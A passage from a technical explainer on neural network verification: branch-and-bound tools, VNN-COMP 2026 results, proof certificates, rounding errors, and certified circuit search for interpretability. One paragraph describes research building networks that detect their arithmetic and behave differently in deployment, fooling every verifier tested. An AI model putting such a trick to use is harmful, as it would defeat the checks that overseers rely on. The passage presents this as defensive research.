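| p inactive | −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

In both cases y is at most 1, so the claim holds. In a larger network, the tool keeps splitting undecided cases until it has ruled out a forbidden output in every case or found a counterexample.

Splitting on all 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network would create about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. But splitting on one neuron often settles others, as the split on p settled q. Katz and colleagues found that after splitting on about 10% of the neurons, the bounds often settled all the rest. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) explains that tools recompute the bounds after each split to settle more neurons and slow the growth of the search tree.

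When a case leads to a contradiction, the tool can sometimes skip other cases too. Suppose it has made eight nested splits and finds that some neuron's lower limit exceeds its upper limit. If the contradiction follows from the first five splits alone, the tool can undo the last three without trying their alternatives.

Checking a larger region also takes much longer, because it leaves more neurons uncertain. For one ACAS Xu input, Katz and colleagues proved that small changes to the input values cannot change the advisory. The proof took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01, 22 minutes for changes of up to 0.05, and four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

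### Fast bounds and complete search

Better bounds can make splitting unnecessary. Instead of giving each neuron a fixed range, a tool can bound it by a straight line. If z lies between −1 and 1, then ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. In the example this gives

y = p + q ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1.

The claim follows with no split, because the two lines preserve the fact that p can only be large when q is small.

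α,β-CROWN, the leading verification tool, combines such lines with branch and bound. It adjusts their slopes to make the bound as tight as possible and takes account of earlier splits when computing new bounds. It can also split the region of inputs instead of a neuron. Smaller regions give tighter lines, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) notes that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of regions at once.

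A method that computes bounds once and never splits is fast but incomplete, meaning it sometimes returns "unknown". Computing interval bounds, for example, takes about as much computation as two forward passes. A complete method always reaches an answer given enough time, but that time can grow exponentially. Froese and colleagues proved that estimating a network's maximum output to within any constant factor is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method can give tight bounds for all networks unless P equals NP.

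### What current tools can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools performed on the same queries. Each query consists of a network, a claim and a time limit. The main track had 3,373 queries on 467 networks, and most tools used one graphics processor with 24 GB of memory.

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the queries. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, solved 92%. PyRAT and NeuralSAT came next with 79% and 78%. The table shows results for α,β-CROWN on six groups of networks.

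| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |
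| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |

The tools have improved greatly. In 2017, Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours per network to check the claim about distant, slower aircraft, and it ran out of time on four of the 45 networks. In 2026, three tools answered every ACAS Xu query within 116 seconds, although on faster hardware.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, and α,β-CROWN solved all its queries, though some allowed only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are tiny, with two or three layers and three attention heads, but attention involves operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. GPT-2 small has more than a thousand times as many parameters as either of them, so verifying a whole language model this way is far beyond what these tools can do. Comparing two networks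 is even harder, because the tool has to treat them as one network with twice as many neurons. Comparing a circuit with its full network would work the same way.

Extra time doesn't always help. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed one of the benchmarks, ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 queries about image classifiers trained to be robust and easier to verify. The verifier ran out of time on 5% of all queries and on 14% of those about the most difficult network.

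Ladner and colleagues' results also show how much splitting contributes. One entrant, SuperSimple, is deliberately basic. It searches for a counterexample by following the gradient, then computes linear bounds without splitting, and stops if neither step settles the claim.

| | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples found | 1,182 | 1,007 |
| Claims proved | 1,982 | 544 |

Simple methods find most of the counterexamples, but proving that none exists usually takes a search. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SuperSimple, which ran without a graphics processor. The designers of several benchmarks had also removed claims that basic linear bounds could easily prove. They did this for the CIFAR-100 networks, on which SuperSimple proved no claims and α,β-CROWN proved 127.

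### Verdicts without proof

Anyone can check a counterexample with one forward pass, and the competition's organisers did this for every counterexample they received. They found corrupted counterexamples from Agate, a new tool, and recorded 955 incorrect results for it. A last-minute bug in the tool had caused the corruption.

When a tool reports that a claim holds, it gives no proof to check, and the competition accepts the verdict unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for instance, samples inputs, searches near those with the most extreme outputs, and reports that the claim holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound", but SobolBox received credit for 204 of them. On a benchmark of image generators, it received credit for nine, one more than any other tool could prove, and was wrong about two other queries.

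The results on vision transformers raise a similar doubt. A tool called ACT reported that all 200 claims hold, whereas α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. The designers had already removed the claims they could find counterexamples to, so a false verdict was unlikely to be detected. ACT gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. It may have a better method for transformers, or some of its 200 verdicts may be false, and the competition results cannot show which.

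Benchmarks with known answers catch some of the mistakes that verification tools make. One benchmark encodes 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and half of the formulas are unsatisfiable. SuperSimple made 14 errors on its 100 queries, but four other tools answered all of them correctly, so formulas of this size are no longer a challenge. Another benchmark contains counterexamples that the usual search methods tend to miss. NeuralSAT gave eight incorrect results on it, and α,β-CROWN gave one, its only error in the main track. These tests help developers find bugs, but they can't confirm a verdict about a new network. Ladner and colleagues name proofs for such verdicts as a long-term goal for the competition.

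### Proving that no counterexample exists

If a tool proves a claim by branch and bound, its search tree can become a certificate. The certificate lists the splits and explains why each final case, or leaf, contains no counterexample. Isac, Barrett and colleagues developed such a format in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) and added it to Marabou, another verification tool.

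In each leaf, the network and the claim reduce to linear inequalities. In the example, a counterexample with p active would have to satisfy all of these:

- y − p − q ≤ 0, because y is the sum of p and q
- p − x ≤ 0, because p is active and equals x
- q ≤ 0, because q is inactive
- x ≤ 1, because of the region
- −y ≤ −1.5, because a forbidden output is at least 1.5

Adding all five inequalities cancels every variable and leaves 0 ≤ −0.5, which is false, so no such input exists. The leaf with p inactive works the same way, with q + x ≤ 0, p ≤ 0 and −x ≤ 1 replacing the three middle lines.

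Here every inequality has a weight of one, but in general the weights can differ. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable weights exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. The certificate for a leaf is the list of weights. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives the conditions a checker has to test: no weight is negative, and in the weighted sum the variables cancel and the right-hand side is below zero. The checker must also confirm that every split covers both the active and the inactive case. The check doesn't depend on how the tool chose the splits or found the weights.

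Isac and colleagues tested their method on ACAS Xu. It produced proofs in almost all cases and added little to the running time.

We can estimate the size of such a proof from the Reluplex results. For the claim about distant, slower aircraft, Reluplex made about 37,000 splits per network, so the tree has about as many leaves. The proofs of Isac and colleagues use a version of Farkas' lemma that handles the limits on single variables separately, so each leaf needs only one weight per equation, or about 300 for an ACAS Xu network. The whole proof would contain about 11 million numbers and take up roughly 90 MB.

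To check a leaf, the checker multiplies each equation by its weight and adds the results. This uses every weight of the network once, so it takes about as much computation as one forward pass. The full check would therefore take about as much as 37,000 forward passes, or half a billion multiplications, not counting any intermediate results stored in the proof. An ordinary computer can do that many multiplications in about a second if it doesn't need exact fractions, while Reluplex took 2.7 hours to find the proof. The check would also take less computation than the sampling test in the previous section, which needed 55,000 passes to estimate a failure rate to within one percentage point. In the worst case, however, the tree has exponentially many leaves, and a shorter proof may not exist.

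### Making proofs shorter

A tool can often replace many leaves with one intermediate result, or lemma. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives an example in which one neuron's output is multiplied by −2 to give the input to a second neuron. A ReLU's output is never negative, so the second neuron's input is never positive and its output is always 0. Once this is proved at the top of the tree, it applies to every case below without a split.

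The straight-line bounds have a similar effect. In the two-neuron example, a proof could use p ≤ (x + 1)/2 and q ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these to y − p − q ≤ 0 and −y ≤ −1.5 gives 0 ≤ −0.5, so the proof needs one leaf instead of two. The checker must then confirm that each line lies above the ReLU, which only requires comparing the two at the ends of the neuron's range.

Each lemma also takes up space, because it needs its own list of weights. During the search, a tool produces many lemmas that the final proof never uses, and removing them makes the proof smaller without weakening it.

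*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* also includes a rule for merging cases. If y is at most 1 when p is active and at most 1 when p is inactive, then y is at most 1 throughout the region. The tool can record this bound as a lemma and reuse it.

The weights in a certificate also show which splits mattered. If a leaf lies below eight splits but only three of them have nonzero weight in its contradiction, the same contradiction rules out every other case that shares those three. *PICID* (2025) uses proofs to learn such combinations of splits during the search, so it can skip the cases that contain them.

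Some tools search in ways that don't fit this format. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) groups tools by the evidence they construct. Some produce a single bound for the whole region. Others divide the region into pieces and bound each one, refute combinations of active and inactive neurons, or compute a set that contains every possible output. A general checker would have to accept all these kinds of evidence.

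### Who checks the checker

A checker is much simpler than a verification tool, but it can also have bugs. One remedy is to prove the checker correct. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) set out a plan for doing this with Marabou's proofs. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) followed with a checker written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and machine-checked proofs of the parts of Farkas' lemma the checker relies on. A user then has to trust Imandra and the checker's specification, but not the verification tool's code.

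*TorchLean* (2026) takes a similar approach in Lean, a proof assistant. It defines in Lean what a neural network computes and proves that interval bounds are correct for that definition. It does not yet reimplement the full search of α,β-CROWN in Lean. When the tightest bounds are needed, it runs an untrusted outside tool and checks the certificate the tool returns.

This division of labour suits tools like Vibecheck, whose code was mostly written by an AI system. The competition found no errors in Vibecheck's results, but nobody would have to rely on that record if the results came with certificates.

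### Rounding errors

Computers usually store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation. Verification tools do the same for speed, because a large query can require millions of steps. Katz and colleagues say exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower. Reluplex measured its accumulated error after every 5,000 main steps and recomputed its equations if the error exceeded 10⁻⁶. Katz and colleagues say this increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee that they are correct.

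Certificates largely solve this problem. The tool can search with rounded numbers, and the checker can use exact fractions for the much smaller task of adding up the final inequalities. Slightly wrong weights do little harm in the version of Farkas' lemma with separate limits. Suppose the variables don't fully cancel, leaving 0.0001x. Since x is at most 1, this adds at most 0.0001, so a total of −0.5 stays below zero. If the error is large enough that the total might not be below zero, the checker rejects the proof.

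Whether a counterexample is valid can also depend on rounding when its output is very close to the limit. In earlier competitions, the organisers accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the conditions, so one tool could correctly prove a claim while another received credit for refuting it. Since 2026, a counterexample has to meet the conditions on the input exactly. If its output misses the forbidden range by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the result as evidence against tools that proved the claim.

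A harder problem is that the proof may describe a different network from the one in use. A proof in exact arithmetic assumes no rounding, but the deployed network rounds at every step. The result can even depend on the order of addition. With standard 32-bit floating-point numbers, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, but 1 if it subtracts first. The left-to-right result is wrong because the format can't represent 16,777,217.

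Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used such effects to build networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic and behave differently in deployment. These networks misled every verification tool the researchers tested. A network is unlikely to have this behavior by accident, but a dishonest prover could build it in, and a valid Farkas certificate for the ideal network would not reveal it.

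Szász and colleagues argue that guarantees for the deployed network take much more computation than guarantees for an idealised one. One option is to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that general software verifiers do not scale well to large networks, whereas tools for idealised networks can handle more than a million neurons for some claims. Engineers working with a large deployed network therefore often verify the idealised version or test the deployed one instead.

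## Searching for a circuit with a certified check

Greedy circuit searches such as ACDC test each removal by running the network on some inputs. Hadad and colleagues keep this kind of search but replace the test with a query to a verification tool, so every circuit the search accepts is faithful over a continuous region of inputs.

### Claims about a region

Let f_G(z) be the output of the full network G on input z, and let f_C(z | α) be the output of circuit C when the components outside it have the values α. A circuit is input-robust over a region Z, for a fixed choice of α and a tolerance δ, if

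‖f_C(z | α) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z.

The region usually consists of small boxes around a few example inputs. A box of radius ε contains every input whose values each differ from the example's by at most ε.

A second definition concerns the patched values. A circuit is patching-robust if, for each example input x,

‖f_C(x | α) − f_G(x)‖ ≤ δ for every α that the full network produces on some z in Z.

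Here the circuit's own input stays fixed, and the values outside the circuit can be any that occur together somewhere in the region.

The four-neuron network from the first section shows how a certified check differs from an ordinary test. Without its final threshold, the network outputs a + b + c. On input 110, the full network and circuit {a} with zero patching both output 1, so a test on this input finds no difference. But if each input can move by 0.1, b can reach 1.1 + 1.1 + 0.1 − 2 = 0.3, and the circuit's output omits this amount. The circuit is input-robust in this box for a tolerance of 0.3 but not for any smaller one. The patching claim gives the same limit, because the value of b copied from the box can be anything from 0 to 0.3.

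A patching claim becomes weaker as its region shrinks. At radius zero, the patched values are the ones the network computes on x, so every circuit passes, including the empty one. In the example, the empty circuit passes at radius 0.1 with a tolerance of 0.5. A small patching-robust circuit is informative only if the region is large enough for the components outside the circuit to vary.

### Two networks in one query

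These claims compare two networks, but a verification tool accepts only one, so Hadad and colleagues join the full network and a copy of the circuit into a single "siamese" network.

For input-robustness, both halves receive the same input, and the components missing from the circuit are constants. For a ten-class image classifier, the combined network has twenty outputs. When the correct class is k, the circuit is input-robust if the tool proves that no input in the region makes y_k and y_(10+k) differ by more than δ.

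For patching-robustness, the first half runs the full network on z, which can be anywhere in the region, while the second half runs the circuit on the fixed input x. Extra connections copy the activations of components outside the circuit from the first half into the second. The tool compares the circuit's output with f_G(x), which is computed beforehand in one forward pass.

A single query can also cover both claims, using three copies of the network: the full network on z′ to supply the patched values, the full network on z to supply the correct output, and the circuit on z. Each copy adds neurons that the tool must bound and may have to split on.

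### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Any test of faithfulness, certified or not, can be combined with different demands on the circuit's size. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four, using a small network built from XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network has two input bits and six nodes:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = x₁ and v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = x₁ ⊕ x₂ and v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂, which is always 0

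The output is the XOR of all six nodes. Equal nodes cancel, so the network outputs x₂. Removing a node drops it from the XOR. A circuit is faithful if it outputs x₂ on all four inputs, and 16 of the 64 possible circuits are faithful.

| Kind of circuit | Requirement, besides being faithful | Circuits that qualify | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is a breaking point | 16 | All six nodes |
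| Locally minimal | Every component is a breaking point | 8 | {v₁, v₂, v₃} |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of components breaks it | 5 | {v₂, v₄} |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | 1 | {v₁} |

The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} is locally minimal because v₂ and v₃ cancel each other, so removing only one of them makes the output wrong. Removing both leaves {v₁}, which still gives the right output, so the circuit is not subset-minimal. The circuit {v₂, v₄} computes x₁ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₂ = x₂. It is subset-minimal because neither node can compute this alone, but it is not the smallest circuit, since {v₁} has only one node.

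The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} is locally minimal, because removing any of its five nodes changes the output, though Hadad and colleagues use it as their example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal. A correct example is the full network, which is quasi-minimal but not locally minimal because it still works without v₆.

The five subset-minimal circuits also give conflicting explanations of the same behaviour. One reads x₂ directly, and the other four reconstruct it from x₁ and x₁ ⊕ x₂. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) makes the general point that certifying a circuit does not identify a unique correct one.

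### How many checks a search needs

When each check is a verification query, how much computation the search takes depends mostly on the number of checks. Hadad and colleagues compare three procedures, all of which start from the full network.

Greedy removal goes through the components once and drops each one whose removal leaves the circuit faithful. It passes through a quasi-minimal circuit at some point, but the circuit it returns need not be locally minimal, because a component that was needed early in the pass may become superfluous later. Suppose three components add 2, −1 and 10 to the output, for a total of 11, and the tolerance is 1. Removing the first would reduce the output to 9, so the algorithm keeps it. It then drops the second, since the output without it is 12. The first could now be removed as well, since the output would be 10, but the algorithm doesn't check it again.

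Repeated removal makes further passes until a pass removes nothing, which leaves a locally minimal circuit. In this example it takes three passes and 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 checks, the worst case for three components.

The binary search that Adolfi and colleagues proposed for quasi-minimal circuits needs the fewest checks.

| Procedure | Checks for n components | 34 components | 72 components | Circuit returned |
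|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | ⌈log₂ n⌉ | 6 | 7 | Quasi-minimal |
| Greedy removal | n | 34 | 72 | Faithful |
| Repeated removal | At most n(n + 1)/2 | 595 | 2,628 | Locally minimal |

If each check takes 41 seconds, roughly the average in one of the experiments below, searching 72 components would take about five minutes with binary search, 50 minutes with greedy removal and up to 30 hours with repeated removal.

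Binary search has a weaker guarantee than greedy removal but can return a smaller circuit. Suppose both try to remove nodes from the XOR network in the order v₆, v₅, v₄, v₃, v₂, v₁. Greedy removal drops v₆ but keeps the other five nodes, because each is a breaking point, and it uses six checks. Binary search first removes v₆, v₅ and v₄ together, which works because v₄ and v₅ cancel. It then finds that it cannot also remove v₃, and returns {v₁, v₂, v₃} after two checks. If the order is reversed, binary search returns all six nodes.

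### When adding components cannot hurt

Greedy removal gets stuck on the XOR network because {v₁} is faithful but the larger circuit {v₁, v₂} is not. A test of faithfulness is monotonic if adding components to a faithful circuit always leaves it faithful. Sufficient reasons have this property, which is why dropping input features one at a time works for them.

With a monotonic test, one greedy pass returns a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the pass returned C, but some smaller circuit C′ inside it were also faithful. Take any component v that is in C but not in C′. The pass kept v because the circuit at that point was unfaithful without it. But the circuit without v still contained all of C′, so by monotonicity it was faithful, which is a contradiction. For 72 components, the pass takes 72 checks and guarantees a stronger result than repeated removal can with 2,628.

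Hadad and colleagues prove that their test is monotonic under three conditions:

- It requires input-robustness over a region Z and patching-robustness over a region Z′ at the same time.
- Z lies inside Z′.
- The activations that Z′ produces are closed under concatenation. That is, if one input gives some components certain values and another input gives other components certain values, a third input in Z′ gives all of them those values together.

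Adding a component v to a circuit replaces v's patched value with the value v computes on z. Since z also belongs to Z′, this value was already a possible patch, and by closure it could occur together with the other patched values. Every run of the larger circuit is therefore among those on which the smaller circuit already passed the check, so adding v cannot increase the largest error.

Closure is very hard to satisfy when the components lie in more than one layer. In a plain feed-forward network, the values in the first layer determine those in the second, so values from the two layers can be combined freely only if the second layer is constant over the whole region. The digit classifier in the experiments is such a network, and Hadad and colleagues do not report checking closure for it. Its certified circuits are still faithful, because the tool checked each of them, but the theorem does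 not establish that they are subset-minimal.

One could guarantee monotonicity by letting each patched neuron take any value in an interval computed layer by layer from Z′. The circuit would then have to withstand combinations of values that no input produces, so it would probably be larger.

### A lower bound from blocking sets

Finding the smallest circuit in a 34-neuron network by testing every subset of neurons would take about 17 billion checks. Hadad and colleagues instead look for blocking sets, which are sets of components such that every faithful circuit includes at least one of them. If the faithfulness test is monotonic, these are exactly the sets whose removal from the full network makes it unfaithful, so one check is enough to determine whether a set is blocking.

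Every faithful circuit contains at least one member of every blocking set. If it missed one, it would lie entirely within the network that remains after removing that set, and monotonicity would make the remainder faithful, which contradicts the definition of a blocking set. Conversely, a circuit that contains a member of every blocking set is faithful, because otherwise everything outside it would form a blocking set that it misses. The smallest faithful circuit is therefore a minimum hitting set of the blocking sets, meaning the smallest set that shares a member with each of them.

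For example, in the four-neuron network with its threshold restored and zero patching, removing a changes the output on 110 and removing c changes it on 001, but removing b never changes it. The blocking sets of size one are therefore {a} and {c}, and the smallest set that hits both is {a, c}. One more check confirms that {a, c} is faithful, so it is a smallest possible circuit.

For larger networks, the algorithm tests all single components, then all pairs, then triples, and so on. After each round, it computes a minimum hitting set of the blocking sets found so far. No faithful circuit can be smaller than this hitting set, because a faithful circuit must include at least one component from every blocking set, including any not yet found. If the hitting set passes the faithfulness check, it is a smallest faithful circuit and the search can stop. Later rounds matter when components can substitute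 for each other, because then only removing them together breaks the network.

Finding a minimum hitting set is NP-complete, but existing solvers often handle it well. The checks take more computation. With 34 neurons there are 6,579 sets of up to three, although the algorithm skips any that contain a known blocking set. Unlike the steps of a greedy search, the checks within a round do not depend on one another, so they can run on many computers at once.

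The lower bound can be wrong if the monotonicity assumption fails. In the XOR network, removing any one of v₁ to v₅ breaks the full network, so the algorithm would record five blocking sets of one node each. Their minimum hitting set is {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅}. This set passes the check, so the algorithm would report five as the smallest possible circuit size, when the true answer is one.

### Certified and sampled circuits compared

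Hadad and colleagues tested their method on four small vision networks, with α,β-CROWN as the verification tool:

- MNIST: a classifier of handwritten digits with hidden layers of 13 and 11 neurons and 10 output neurons. It has 10,479 parameters and 95.2% accuracy.
- CIFAR-10: a residual network that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes.
- GTSRB: a convolutional network that recognises 43 kinds of German traffic sign.
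- TaxiNet: a convolutional network that estimates a control value for a taxiing aircraft from a picture of the runway.

The components were neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the others. Each circuit had to explain the network's output on a group of three images, and each network had at least 100 groups. For the classifiers, all three images in a group came from the same class. The greedy search removed components starting from the last layers, using zero patching. One version of the search checked the circuit only on the three images, and the other had to certify it over boxes around them. For the classifiers, the test compared only the logit (score) of the correct class.

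The table gives averages. "Robust" is the share of sampled circuits that the verification tool later found to be input-robust. All the certified circuits were input-robust.

| Network | Components | Radius | Tolerance | Sampled: time | Sampled: size | Sampled: robust | Certified: time | Certified: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 0.31 s | 12.6 | 19.2% | 612 s | 15.8 |
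| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 0.015 | 2.0 | 0.23 s | 16.5 | 46.5% | 2,971 s | 19.2 |
| GTSRB | 48 | 0.001 | 5.0 | 0.11 s | 28.9 | 27.6% | 991 s | 29.6 |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 0.005 | 0.92 | 0.01 s | 5.8 | 9.5% | 180 s | 6.8 |

Certification added between one and three components on average, so most sampled circuits failed because they were missing only a few. On MNIST, certified circuits contained an average of 4.1 neurons that the sampled ones lacked and left out 0.8 that the sampled ones included.

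Certifying a circuit for MNIST took about 2,000 times as long as sampling. The ratio may be far higher, because the same sampling search took less than 0.03 seconds in runs with other radii. Each certified check took roughly 20 seconds on average for the three smaller networks and 41 for CIFAR-10. Hadad and colleagues allowed the tool 45 seconds of splitting per query. The search has to undo any removal that the tool cannot certify in time, so a certified circuit may contain components that a search with more time would remove.

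The sampled search is a weak baseline because it checks only three points. The results show that agreement on a few images is little evidence of agreement on nearby inputs. It remains unclear how well a search that takes less computation than the certified one would do if it also tried random or deliberately chosen points inside the boxes. The comparison excludes the 1–5% of cases in which the tool could not decide whether a sampled circuit was robust.

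The radius strongly affects what a certified circuit can explain, as further MNIST runs with the same tolerance show.

| Radius | Sampled circuits that were robust | Certified size | Certified time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 46% | 14.5 | 677 s |
| 0.01 | 19% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| 0.05 | 0% | 28.8 | 1,700 s |

At the largest radius, the circuit contains 29 of the 34 neurons, so it explains very little. This happens at a smaller radius in TaxiNet, where certified circuits keep an average of 7.9 of the 8 filters at a radius of 0.01. Either the behaviour over a larger region depends on most of the network, or the tool can no longer prove that removals are safe.

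The tolerance matters just as much. For MNIST at a radius of 0.01, certified circuits have 22 neurons with a tolerance of 0.5 and 12 with a tolerance of 3. The tolerances in the main experiment are generous. If the other logits stay the same, adding 2 to a class's logit multiplies its odds by about 7, and adding 5, the tolerance for GTSRB, multiplies them by about 150. TaxiNet's tolerance equals the network's typical error.

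A circuit can also meet the tolerance and still choose another class, because the test ignores the other logits. Hadad and colleagues therefore tried a test on MNIST that required the correct class to keep half of its original lead over the runner-up. Sampled circuits were robust much more often on this test, at 73%, and averaged 5.2 neurons, compared with 12.0 for certified circuits. When a stricter test limited the change in every logit to 4, only 6% of sampled circuits were robust, and the certified circuits grew to 28 neurons.

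### Certified patching

In the patching experiment, Hadad and colleagues fixed the images and let the values outside the circuit vary. They searched for circuits using zero patching, mean patching, or a certified check over every set of values that the surrounding box can produce. They then tested all the circuits for patching-robustness.

| Network | Radius | Tolerance | Zero: size | Zero: robust | Mean: size | Mean: robust | Certified: size | Certified: time |
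|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.5 | 20.0 | 58.0% | 19.2 | 55.7% | 17.0 | 715 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 65.1 | 46.4% | 64.1 | 33.3% | 65.6 | 5,409 s |
| GTSRB | 0.005 | 2.0 | 32.6 | 38.0% | 33.4 | 40.5% | 34.3 | 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 0.01 | 0.92 | 5.8 | 57.1% | 5.4 | 63.3% | 5.4 | 176 s |

Again, all the certified circuits were robust. For MNIST they were also smaller than the others. This is not very surprising, because values taken from nearby images are close to those the network would have computed, whereas zeros and means can be far off. The certified circuits shrank to 11.3 neurons at a radius of 0.005 and grew to 23.2 at 0.05.

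The circuits found by patching with zeros or means were tested on a criterion they hadn't been selected to meet, so their failures show how much the results depend on the choice of patching, rather than a fault in the search. The CIFAR-10 result is the least informative because the circuits keep about 65 of 72 filters and the percentages exclude the 31% of robustness checks on which the tool ran out of time.

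A final experiment required both kinds of robustness on 50 individual MNIST images, with a radius of 0.01 for inputs, 0.012 for patches and a tolerance of 2. It compared binary search, greedy removal and the hitting-set method. The hitting-set method considered blocking sets of up to three neurons and ran its queries in 14 parallel processes. Binary search was fastest but found the largest circuits. Greedy removal took longer and found smaller ones. The hitting-set method was slowest, but its lower bounds showed that some of the greedy circuits might already be as small as possible. Some of the hitting sets also passed the check themselves.

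No circuit was smaller than its lower bound, which is consistent with monotonicity but does not prove that the test was monotonic. Hadad and colleagues excluded one search that ended with an empty circuit. In that search, the patching region was so small that the network's output stayed within the tolerance even when every component took its value from another input.

### Certificates for larger models

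All four networks are tiny compared with a language model, and the regions contain only slight variations of chosen images. So far, researchers have been able to certify only narrower claims about larger models.

One option is to certify the search instead of the circuit. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a circuit would change if somebody edited the set of example images. The method deletes most of the examples at random, runs any circuit search on the rest, and repeats this many times. It keeps only the neurons that the search selects almost every time. Suppose it deletes each example with probability 0.9, and the search selects a neuron in more than 95% of the runs. Five edits can affect a run only if at least one of the edited examples survives deletion, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. After any five edits, the search would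 therefore still select the neuron in more than half of the runs.

This method needs no verification tool, so Anani and colleagues could apply it to classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their circuits were up to 45% smaller than uncertified ones and up to 91% more accurate. But the certificate covers only which neurons belong to the circuit, not whether the circuit matches the network on untested inputs.

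*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies claims about single attention heads in language models. Zhang and colleagues examined two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small that earlier work on the names task had identified as detecting repeated names. The claim was that the token receiving the most attention stays the same when every number in the tokens' embeddings, which represent them inside the model, changes by at most 0.0005. They could certify this on all 60 test sentences for one head, but on only one sentence for the other. Even changes of 0.001–0.002 cover only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the certified region contains no other sentence. In deeper layers, their bounds also rely on an error estimated from samples, with a safety factor, which is weaker than a proof.

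Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a doubled network much like that of Hadad and colleagues, but to check a different kind of explanation. Researchers often train a sparse network to imitate one part of a language model and then interpret the sparse network. The verification query bounds the difference between the two on the same input. On GPT-2, the guaranteed bound was loose and grew in later layers. The errors found by targeted attacks also grew, so the verification tool was not the only cause. Training a sparse autoencoder with verification in mind lowered its bound by about 90%. Ladner and Althoff check each layer separately, over a region built from sampled activations, because current tools cannot follow a set of inputs through the whole model.

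In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) certified a complete circuit for choosing the right closing quotation mark in a model the size of GPT-2 small, but had to modify the model first. Somani removed the normalisation layers, which are hard to express for a solver, and replaced the relevant attention heads with short programs. The resulting circuit has three edges, and exact checks of all its properties on 1,280 fixed prompts took 67 seconds.

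Running the 1,280 prompts through the circuit would already show whether it answers them correctly, apart from rounding. The solver mainly adds a guarantee that small changes to the final activations cannot alter the answer. Attempts to verify circuits found in the trained model had failed. On a similar task with brackets, Somani could match the required answers exactly only by keeping all 144 attention heads.

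## Using an explanation to shorten a proof

In the previous sections, the explanation was the claim to be proved. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead starts with a claim about the whole model, such as "it answers at least 95% of inputs correctly", and uses an explanation of how the model works to prove that claim in fewer steps. On this view, an explanation is good to the extent that it gives a short proof of a tight bound on performance.

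### A general argument and a computation

Let s be a model's average score over some distribution of inputs. The goal is to prove that s is at least some number b. The proof has two parts:

- a program C, which reads the weights of a model and returns a number;
- a mathematical argument Q, which shows that for every model of the same architecture, the number C returns is at most that model's average score.

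Running C on the actual weights gives b, and Q guarantees that b is a lower bound. The whole proof is Q plus a record of the run. Q is short compared with the model's weights, so Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in C. They measure tightness by b/s.

C could always return 0, which takes almost no computation but gives a vacuous bound. At the other extreme, it could run the model on every possible input, which gives the exact score but takes the most computation. An explanation is useful if it leads to a program that gives a better bound than 0 with less computation than running the model on every input.

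The explanation guides the design of C, but the proof never assumes that the explanation is true. Because Q covers all possible weights, a mistaken explanation can make the bound lower but can't make it false. The method therefore works even when the prover is untrusted. The checker has to verify Q once and can then run C on any number of models.

C saves work by leaving parts of the model unexamined, so it must assume the worst about them. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation, a kind of patching in which the unexplained parts take whichever values worsen the score most.

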